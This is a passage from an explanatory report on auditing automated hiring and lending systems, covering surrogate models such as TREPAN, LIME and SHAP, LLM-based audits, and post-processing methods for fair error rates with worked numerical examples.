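| Under three years of unbroken employment | 450 | Reject | 30 | 420 |
| Three years or more, test score of at least 60 | 400 | Select | 360 | 360 |
| Three years or more, test score below 60 | 150 | Reject | 30 | 120 |
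| Total | 1,000 | | 420 | 900 |

The tree's fidelity is 900/1,000, or 90%. For comparison, a copy that rejected everyone would have a fidelity of 58%, because the system rejects 580 of the 1,000 applicants.

The tree gives the auditor a possible cause to investigate. Suppose the system rejected 64 qualified applicants from group B and 60 from group A, and that 48 of the 64 but only 15 of the 60 are in the branch for short unbroken employment. Rejections in that branch then remove 30% of all qualified applicants in group B and 5% of those in group A. Rejections in the other two branches together remove 10% and 15%, so the whole gap in true positive rates arises from people with short or interrupted careers.

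The auditor can test this by resubmitting the 48 applications with the employment gaps filled in. If the decisions change, the system does penalise gaps. If they don't, the tree has probably picked up something that tends to accompany a gap, such as part-time work.

The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented an algorithm called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms divide the remaining examples at every split, so the lowest splits may rest on a handful of cases. TREPAN can always get more data because the neural network can label any case. Before choosing each split, TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases that would reach that point in the tree. It generates any it lacks, drawing each input's value from its distribution in the training data.

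TREPAN next extends the branch that contains the most disagreement between the tree and the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the two disagree. In the hiring tree, the three branches score 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03, so TREPAN would extend the middle one, even though the last one has the lowest fidelity.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks, limiting each tree to 15 splits. They compared the resulting trees with ones that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

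| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, the tree copied from the network was more accurate than the tree learned from the data, though for promoters the difference could be due to chance. The copies were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 splits on average and C4.5's had 155, though TREPAN's splits can be more complicated, for example "at least two of these three conditions hold". A readable copy can therefore keep some of the opaque model's extra accuracy, which is a good reason to make one even when the original data is available.

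### Comparing a copy with what really happened

A copy shows what a system rewards and penalises but not whether the facts justify it. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, therefore train two readable models on the same cases. One imitates the system's risk score, and the other predicts the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both are additive models, which means that each input has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves:

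g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here h₀ is a constant, hᵢ is the curve for input i, and hᵢⱼ is any extra effect of two inputs together. This form makes the two models easy to compare, and the auditor never has to query the system. Subtracting the outcome model's curve for age from the copy's curve shows the ages at which the system assigns more risk than the outcomes warrant.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a score whose formula they knew. Other researchers had proposed this simple score for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon: three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues applied it to 126,457 stops and trained a copy to predict the results from 40 inputs. The copy recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs a weight of zero.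 This was an easy test because the score and the copy are both additive.

A harder test used data that the Chicago police department had released about a score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The department had said which eight of the 16 inputs in the data the score used. Tan and colleagues gave the copy all 16, and it assigned importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The unused inputs were informative in the outcome model, so the copy did not ignore them merely because they were useless. This is the best evidence that a copy can reveal which inputs a real system uses, though it relies on the department's own statement of what the score used. A flat curve for race means only that people who are alike on the other inputs get the same score whatever their race, and the average scores of two racial groups could still be far apart.

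The results for COMPAS, the reoffending score, are less reliable. The copy assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the record of reoffending warranted. But its scores typically differed from those of COMPAS by about two points on a ten-point scale, and more complex types of model were no more accurate at copying COMPAS.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether the auditor's data lacks an important input that the system uses. If it does, the copy and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. For COMPAS, their errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13, whereas for the other three systems in the study it was close to zero. The data, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county, may therefore lack something that COMPAS used. If that missing input differs between racial groups, the copy could show its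 effect as an effect of race. The racial difference is worth investigating, but it has not yet been shown to come from COMPAS itself.

### Copies that replace the original

Unceta and colleagues, whose affiliations include the data arm of the bank BBVA, use copies to fix problems as well as to find them. A company may be unable to retrain a model because it no longer has the training data or because a vendor keeps the model closed. It can still train a copy with different properties and use that instead. For example, a bank might lose access to a government estimate of applicants' incomes, or move a Mexican credit model to Spain, where the law does not allow credit scoring by gender. In either case it could train a copy that works without the input. (Unceta and colleagues warn that leaving out gender is not enough if other inputs carry the same information.)

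Unceta and colleagues tried the method on a bank's data about 1,328 Mexican mortgage borrowers from 2015, none of whom had been clients before. The original model, which combined 100 small decision trees, predicted defaults with 79% accuracy. They set aside the training data, generated a million artificial applicants at random, recorded the model's prediction for each and trained simple copies on the results.

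| Copy | Fidelity on real borrowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.5% | 75.8% |
| Tree with one level | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| Tree with two levels | 85.9% | 72.2% |
| Tree with three levels | 87.5% | 71.7% |
| Tree of unlimited depth | 89.5% | 73.1% |

Two levels of questions were enough to reproduce 86% of the model's decisions, and further levels added little. As with TREPAN, the copy was also more accurate than a model of the same type trained directly on the real data, a logistic regression that was only 73% accurate. But the accuracy test involved only about 266 borrowers, so this difference amounts to about seven people.

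A bigger weakness of the accuracy figures is that 77% of the borrowers repaid their loans, so predicting repayment for everyone would have been more accurate than every copy in the table. The experiment shows that a bank can reproduce most of a model's decisions without the original data, but it gives little reason to use the copy to decide who gets a loan.

### Explaining one decision with LIME

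A simple copy of the whole system may be wrong about the one decision a rejected applicant wants explained. Suppose the hiring system gives equal credit for each year of experience up to five and none after that. A copy with a single weight for experience would understate the effect of another year for someone with two years and overstate it for someone with nine. But a straight line fitted only to applicants with close to two years of experience, or only to those with close to nine, would describe the system perfectly in that range.

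Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the rejection of one application, LIME would:

1. make many variations of the application by removing items at random;
2. record the system's output for each variation;
3. give more weight to variations that are closer to the original;
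4. fit a linear model that uses only a few items to the weighted results.

In symbols, the explanation of case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, z is a variation and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which items it keeps. L is the weighted sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the variation's distance from the original case x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A variation at a distance of σ/2 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at 2σ gets 0.02.

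Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than K items, which limits each explanation to K items. Finding the exact best K items would take too long, so LIME picks them with a standard selection method and then calculates their weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to models that used at most ten words to classify each product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the models used.

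They also showed that explanations can expose a fault that an accuracy test misses. They trained a model to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts from the same collection. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group. The model's accuracy fell to 57% on web pages from elsewhere. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the original collection (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%). Choosing by the accuracy test would have meant picking the worse model, but most participants, who were recruited online and were not experts in machine learning, chose the better one after seeing explanations of a few predictions.

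In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, but a rise from 12 to 25 is large. Anybody could also recognise this fault once it was pointed out, whereas a hiring model's reliance on, say, a particular postcode would be harder to interpret.

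### Dividing a prediction among its inputs with SHAP

LIME's explanation depends on how the user measures distance and on the value of σ, and neither has an obviously right choice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a method that follows from stated principles. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team members and the prediction as the winnings.

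Let F be the set of all inputs, and let v(S) be the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The attribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when j becomes known. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The attribution is therefore the average effect of revealing j, over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs.

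Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that it should approve a loan, using only income and postcode. For one applicant, the value is 0.40 with neither input known, 0.55 with income alone, 0.45 with postcode alone and 0.30 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 |
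| Postcode first | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 |
| Average | 0 | −0.10 |

The attributions account for the whole prediction: 0.40 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.30. But income's attribution is zero even though income changes the value by 0.15 in either order, because it helps the applicant on its own and hurts in combination with this postcode. The model might have learned, for example, that high stated incomes from this area are often false. An input that never changes the value always gets an attribution of zero, but a zero does not prove that the input never changes the value. An auditor who finds a zero next to a protected attribute should therefore check how it combines with other inputs before concluding that it has no effect. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go much further and argue that no after-the-fact explanation can certify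 a model as fair.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, these are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy). An absent input gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution does not fall (consistency).

They also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula instead of measuring closeness. For a variation that keeps k of M inputs, the weight is

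(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. With four inputs, variations that keep one or three of them get a weight of 0.25, and those that keep two get 0.125. Variations that keep all or none get infinite weight, so the simple model has to match them exactly. SHAP is thus a local surrogate too, with weights that no longer depend on the user's taste.

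Exact calculation is rarely practical. The data on Mexican mortgages has 19 inputs, which gives 524,288 possible sets of known inputs, so software usually works from a sample of these sets. It often fills in the unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones, which can mean evaluating the model on unrealistic people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

### Turning numbers into reasons

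Few rejected applicants could use a list of attributions, so developers have begun using language models to put these lists into words. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary loan refusal. The attributions are −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an income of $28,000, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. The resulting answer lists the credit score as the most influential factor, followed by income and debt.

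That answer matches the numbers. The imaginary system then adds that with an income of about $50,000, income might no longer count against the applicant. The numbers can't establish this, because an attribution divides up one prediction and doesn't show what the model would predict at a different income. To give that advice, the lender has to run the model again with the higher income.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* examined whether a language model could help a lender by putting a ranking of inputs from SHAP or a similar method into words, or by working out the ranking itself. It concluded that language models are best suited to the first task and should not replace the methods that calculate the rankings.

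### Copying the decisions of language models

Recruiters now also use general-purpose language models to judge candidates. These models read free text and have far too many parameters for anyone to inspect, but their scores are as easy to copy as any other model's. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, copied the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model used at Malt, the European freelancer marketplace where they work.

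They started from real profiles of software developers in France and generated 10,800 artificial ones, varying skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education and names independently. They paired each profile with 16 job descriptions, had the model score each of the 172,800 pairs out of ten three times, and fitted a linear model to the average scores. Because the characteristics varied independently, the weight on each one measures its own average effect. This copy also avoids the problem of missing inputs, which may have distorted the copy of COMPAS.

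The linear model accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. A random forest, which can represent much more complicated rules, accounted for 93%, so in this setting the language model behaved almost as if it were adding up points.

| Difference from a strong reference candidate | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
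| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 |

The copy showed that the model marked down freelancers who charged more than the client offered and also those who charged less, which the platform might not have guessed. The model's comments described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience.

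The effects of names were too small to distinguish from zero, but an average of zero can hide effects that cancel out, as with income in the SHAP example. When Hoffmann and colleagues let the weights differ between groups, they found that an otherwise ideal candidate with an Arabic name lost 0.026 points. The model penalized such candidates less for a lack of experience (by 0.071 points) and more for a missing track record (by 0.068). These differences are tiny compared with the penalty for inexperience and would matter only between nearly equal candidates. But when the model ranked candidates side by side instead of scoring them separately, it relied more on sociodemographic characteristics. An auditor therefore has to copy the system in the form recruiters use.

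*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a similar audit for lending, in which a language model decides on mortgage applications that differ in credit score and in whether the applicant has a typically Black or white name. A regression then estimates the gap between the two groups within each band of credit scores, holding constant income, location, loan amount and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. This can reveal a gap that affects only borderline applicants, which an overall average might hide. The regression also covers the model's confidence in each decision, so it can detect a difference too small to change any outcome.

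*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses SHAP to check a language model's explanations of its own decisions. It compares the inputs the model lists as important with attributions calculated from the model's outputs, and treats any mismatch as a warning sign. A lender that passed on the model's explanations without such a check could be giving applicants plausible reasons that were not the basis for the decision.

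### Having a language model make the copy

Language models can also act as auditors. The most informative test so far is in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026). They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They also made 24 altered versions, each with one planted flaw: predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send them invented patients and see the predictions, but it was not told which models had flaws.

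GPT-6 Astra's copies accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, on average, compared with 95.9% for an additive copy that Liu and Yang fitted themselves. For two neural networks, they also let GPT-6 Astra see the internal weights, which raised the figure only from 94.7% to 95.1%. That supports the claim that inputs and outputs are enough to make a good copy, at least for small networks. But a typical GPT-6 Astra copy had 128 terms, against 42 in Liu and Yang's. No doctor could take in 128 terms at a glance, so much of the purpose of a simple copy was lost.

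GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. It missed only the weakest of the reversed risk factors, in all three attempts. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three types of flaw found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also listed the three types, so the experiment does not show how well it would find a flaw that nobody had thought of.

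The audits also produced many false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass. In 15% of all the checkable reports, the researchers couldn't find what was described. Even for the eight models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 audits reported at least one problem.

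Faithful copies also revealed little about medicine, because much of what they reproduced was noise that the original models had learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

The false alarms are easier to handle because each one is a claim about how the model responds to certain inputs. A program can run the model on those inputs and discard any false claims before a doctor or regulator has to read them.

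## The view that unfair outputs can be corrected without retraining the model

An explanation can show why the hiring system rejects so many qualified people from group B, but it doesn't stop the rejections. Training a new model is slow, and an employer who only rents the system can't do it. Supporters of post-processing would instead keep the model and change its outputs.

### The case for correcting outputs

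To set up a correction, an employer needs a table of past cases that lists each person's group, the system's output and the true outcome. After that, most methods need only the system's output for each new applicant and that applicant's group. As Benítez-Peña and colleagues note, post-processing treats the model as a black box, so the same program can correct a neural network, a set of decision trees or a vendor's closed product.

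Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that setting a correction took little computing time compared with one well-known method of building fairness into training, which took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

Post-processing can also meet a chosen target exactly on the data used to set it, whereas methods that change the training usually only come close. This does not guarantee that the result will last in use or that the law allows it. The correction is also easy to inspect. For the hiring system, it is two percentages that an auditor can read and test.

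The hardest requirement to meet is the true outcomes, which an employer usually has to estimate for rejected applicants.

### Finding error rates that both groups can reach

The best-known method, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), mainly targets equalized odds. It plots each group as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. In the hiring example, group A is at (0.20, 0.80) and group B is at (0.10, 0.60). Equalized odds requires the two points to coincide.

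Someone who sees only the system's yes-or-no decisions can move a group's point by overruling some decisions at random. Rejecting some selected applicants moves the point in a straight line towards (0, 0), where nobody gets the job, and accepting some rejected applicants moves it in a straight line towards (1, 1), where everybody does. Combining these changes can move the point anywhere in the four-sided region whose corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), the group's present point and the point it would have if the employer reversed every decision.

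The employer can choose any point that lies in both groups' regions, and wants the one with the fewest errors. Hardt and colleagues show that this is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that software solves quickly. With two groups it is simple enough to solve by hand, because the best point lies where the upper edges of the two regions cross:

- Group A, rejecting some selected applicants: TPR = 4 × FPR
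- Group B, accepting some rejected applicants: TPR = 0.60 + (0.40/0.90) × (FPR − 0.10)

Setting these equal gives a false positive rate of 0.156 and a true positive rate of 0.625.

This point is the best because moving away from it in either direction increases the total number of errors. Each extra percentage point of false positives adds 5.4 errors among the 540 unqualified applicants. Up to the crossing, it also raises the true positive rate by four points, which removes 18.4 errors among the 460 qualified applicants. Beyond the crossing, it raises that rate by only 0.44 points, which removes about two errors.

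Group A reaches the shared point if the employer rejects about 22% of its selected applicants at random, because 0.625/0.80 = 0.78. Group B reaches it if the employer accepts 6.25% of its rejected applicants at random.

This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing a qualified person were more than about 2.6 times as bad as hiring an unqualified one, the best shared point would be (1, 1), and the employer would have to hire everyone. Very few corrections are possible when the only information available is a yes-or-no decision.

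### What the correction costs

| | Before | After (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Selected from group A | 300 | 234 |
| Selected and qualified, group A | 240 | 188 |
| Selected from group B | 120 | 138 |
| Selected and qualified, group B | 96 | 100 |
| Precision, group A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision, group B | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The corrected system satisfies equalized odds and passes the four-fifths rule, but mainly by treating group A worse. It selects about 52 fewer qualified people from group A and only four more from group B. Most of the extra people selected from group B are unqualified, because fewer than a quarter of those the system rejected were qualified and the employer picks among them without knowing which ones are. The two shortlists no longer have the same precision, and group B's is lower, which gives a hiring manager a reason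 to trust it less.

Raising group B to group A's present rates would be far better, but random changes can't do that because they add no information about which of group B's rejected applicants are qualified.

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker target, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. With yes-or-no decisions, the most accurate way to meet it in this example is to reject a quarter of group A's selected applicants at random and leave group B's decisions unchanged. Accuracy is then 74.7% and the impact ratio is exactly 0.80, but no additional applicants from group B are selected.

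Hardt and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that it gives employers an incentive to find better information about the worst-served group, because that group limits the accuracy of the whole system. This argument is reasonable if the lost accuracy hurts the employer, but it also hurts the 52 qualified people from group A, who can't change the model.

The correction also ignores why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical scores. One uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which predicts the outcome only because it reveals their group. The other uses something like wealth, which differs between groups but directly affects whether a person can repay a loan. Many people would object more strongly to the language score. But the scores, groups and outcomes can have identical statistics in both situations, so any method that relies only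 on those three things must make the same correction in both.

### Using scores instead of decisions

Much of the cost in the hiring example comes from choosing people at random. If the employer can see the scores behind the decisions, it can choose people near the cut-off. Suppose the system selects everyone who scores above 65, and the applicants are distributed as follows:

| Group and score | Qualified | Unqualified |
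|---|---|---|
| A, above 70 | 210 | 45 |
| A, 66 to 70 | 30 | 15 |
| B, above 65 | 96 | 24 |
| B, 61 to 65 | 16 | 12 |

If the employer selects people above 70 in group A and above 60 in group B, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.15. Accuracy is 78.1%, about one percentage point below the original, and nobody's result depends on chance. The improvement comes from choosing more carefully whose decisions to change. Of the 28 extra people accepted from group B, 57% are qualified, compared with 23% of everyone the system had rejected from that group. Of the 45 people newly rejected from group A, 67% are qualified, compared with 80% of everyone it had selected from that group.

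The two cut-offs in this example match perfectly, which seldom happens with real data. A group's ROC curve plots its error rates at every possible cut-off, and two groups' curves may cross only at the ends, where the system selects everybody or nobody. When that happens, Hardt and colleagues use two cut-offs for a group. People above the higher one are always selected, people below the lower one never are, and a weighted coin toss decides for those in between. Equal opportunity doesn't need the coin toss if the curves have no jumps. Accepting a small gap in error rates can make it unnecessary for equalized odds too. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 was enough.

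Reject-option classification, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012, also changes decisions near the cut-off. It gives favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group within a band where the model is least certain, according to the documentation for AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. With a cut-off of 65 and a band of five points on each side, the employer would accept group B's applicants from 61 to 65 and reject group A's from 66 to 70. Separate cut-offs of 70 for group A and 60 for group B would produce the same decisions.

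Reject-option classification is therefore a restricted version of group cut-offs, in which the two cut-offs move equally far in opposite directions. This simplifies the search but rules out solutions that require moving one group's cut-off further than the other's. By default, AIF360 searches for a statistical parity difference between −0.05 and 0.05. The example gives −0.055, so the software would continue searching.

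### Keeping the scores meaningful

Some employers want to give managers a probability that each applicant is qualified, but a correction that equalizes error rates can make those probabilities misleading. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines how far error rates can be equalized if scores must stay calibrated within each group.

They extend the error rates to scores. The false positive rate becomes the average score of unqualified people, and the false negative rate becomes one minus the average score of qualified people. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, calibration implies:

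false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × false positive rate

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the base rate differs between two groups, calibrated scores cannot give both groups the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless prediction is perfect. Pleiss and colleagues add that calibrated scores can still equalize either rate alone, or one weighted sum of the two.

Pleiss and colleagues' method, usually called calibrated equalized odds, matches one error measure across groups by making scores less accurate for the better-served group. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in that group with the group's average.

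Suppose qualified applicants have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.60 in group B, so the false negative rates are 0.30 and 0.40. If everyone in group A received the group's average score of 0.50, its rate would be 0.50. The share of group A whose scores must change is then

(0.40 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.5

The correction would discard the individual scores of half of group A's applicants. Both groups would then have a false negative rate of 0.40, but group A's false positive rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 while group B's stayed at 0.27, widening the gap from 3 to 13 percentage points.

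Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. For income predictions, it equalized false negative rates for men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates. For heart disease predictions, it added little error because middle-aged and older patients already had similar weighted error rates. The method was impossible to apply to COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, because matching the false positive rate of African American defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same average score.

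The researchers dislike their solution because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and withholds information about people chosen at random, which would be hard to accept in a hospital or a court. But they prove that no calibrated method can match the groups' error rates with fewer errors unless someone finds a better model for the worse-served group. They advise that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weak form of both.

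### Correcting the scores of many subgroups

A system can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still underrate some of its members. If a lender gave every member the group's average chance of repaying, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for the group but too low for its more reliable borrowers. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping subgroups.

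More precisely, for any subgroup S in the collection, the average true probability among members of S who receive a score of v should be within a small tolerance, α, of v. The collection might contain every subgroup defined by four characteristics, such as "group B, career break, degree, lives outside the city".

The algorithm starts with the existing scores and repeats three steps:

1. Look for a subgroup and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score by more than the tolerance.
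2. Shift the scores of those people towards the average outcome.
3. Search again, and stop when no such subgroup remains.

For example, suppose 20 applicants from group B with career breaks score 0.60, and 16 of them, or 80%, are qualified. The algorithm raises their scores to 0.80. (Real subgroups would be much larger, since 20 people are too few to rely on.) Averaged over the 1,000 applicants, the squared error falls by 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008. Every correction reduces the error in this way, and the error can't go below zero, so the process must end.

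Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final squared error exceeds that of the original model by less than 6α, and large changes to the scores improve accuracy. Because the algorithm chooses subgroups based on the data, it could fit chance patterns, so they use techniques from privacy research to prevent this.

Multicalibration also uses more information than group cut-offs. If two people from group B have the same score, a cut-off must treat them alike, but multicalibration can distinguish between them using the details in their applications. It could therefore identify some of the 64 qualified people from group B whom the system rejected, instead of accepting rejected applicants at random.

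Searching through the subgroups takes the most computation. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 77,520 subgroups defined by four of them, and the basic algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that faster methods exist for some well-structured collections of subgroups, but probably not in general.

Multicalibration is not designed to equalize error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues doubt that unequal rates always indicate discrimination. They imagine a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on those shares of days. On dry days, the forecasts for the wetter city are much further off, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. They accept that equalized odds may be appropriate as a deliberate remedy for past disadvantage. They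 also warn that multicalibration cannot repair unfair data, so it would carry over any bias in past managers' ratings.

Evidence on how much post-processing helps in practice is mixed. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a finding by Hansen and co-authors that the correction has limited effect on tabular data, which most hiring and credit models use. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) is more encouraging for cases where true outcomes are scarce, because it found that corrections fitted with weak labels, which carry only partial information about outcomes, could improve even models trained on clean labels.

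### Meeting several criteria, or working without group labels

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) presents a method that aims to satisfy several fairness measures at once, allowing small gaps in each because exact equality is generally impossible. The method first works out which error rates each group should have, then combines group cut-offs with random changes to reach them. Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision to 0.05 each.

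| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Income, before | Income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gap in precision | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gap in share of rejected people who were true positive cases | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

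The method came close to all four targets, but the measure in the last row, which was not a target, got much worse. The loss of accuracy seems mostly unavoidable, since even a hypothetical correction with access to the test answers reached only 0.62 and 0.69. Targeting fewer criteria reduces accuracy much less. On the income data, a rival method that targeted only equalized odds lost about one percentage point.

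Jiang and Dobriban report that their method intervened in only about 6% of COMPAS decisions and 3% of income decisions. These figures count the random changes but exclude people whose result changed because a cut-off moved. Changing 3% of decisions could not by itself lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

All the methods that use group cut-offs need to know each applicant's group when making the decision. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, avoid this by running the model twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averaging the results:

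corrected score = ½ × [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

If the model scores an applicant 0.62 as a member of group A and 0.54 as a member of group B, the corrected score is 0.58 whichever group the applicant belongs to. Across three datasets and three types of model, this correction reduced the gap in selection rates by up to 38% and the average odds difference by up to 45%. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

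The method works only on models that take the protected attribute as an input. If the hiring system is not given an applicant's group but penalises career breaks, both runs give the same score and averaging them changes nothing. This probably explains why most of the gap in selection rates remained even in the best case.

### Whether it is better to train for fairness

Most researchers have pursued fairness through methods other than post-processing. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2024 review that counted 212 publications on changing the training process and only 56 on post-processing. One reason to prefer changing the training process is that a later correction can use only the information the finished model has kept, and the model may have discarded information that a fair system needs.

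*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its outputs are corrected after training. In a hiring version of the paper's example, half of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and 95% of the qualified people are in group A while 95% of the unqualified are in group B. A skills test gives the right answer for 90% of people, whatever their group. The most accurate yes-or-no model ignores the test, selects everyone in group A and is right 95% of the time. Its decisions contain no information except the applicant's group, so the only way to equalize the groups' error rates is to give everyone the same chance of selection, which reduces accuracy to 50%. A model that used only the test would have satisfied equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

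The result changes if the model outputs good probabilities. Applicants from group A would score 0.99 if they passed the test and 0.68 if they failed, and those from group B would score 0.32 and 0.01. Cut-offs of 0.80 for group A and 0.20 for group B would select exactly the people who passed, which restores the 90%.

Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let d be the largest difference, for any group and cut-off, between the error rates of the actual scores and the best possible scores. If each error counts as 1, the corrected system's expected loss exceeds that of the best fair system by at most 2√2 × d. With d = 0.01, the difference is less than three percentage points of accuracy.

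But a model's scores are not always good enough to correct. Woodworth and colleagues also show that a model limited to one input will use group membership instead of the test, and no correction can then recover the information from the test. They conclude that training has to account for fairness. Their own procedure still ends with a post-processing correction on fresh data, because training alone does not close the whole gap.

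Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to find out whether such failures happen with real data. Ten of their eleven tests used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. These covered five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, each tested first with four racial groups and then with two. The eleventh test used a survey of medical care. For each test, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four methods were ordinary types of model, and the other 16 combined a model with a technique that changes the data or the training to improve fairness.

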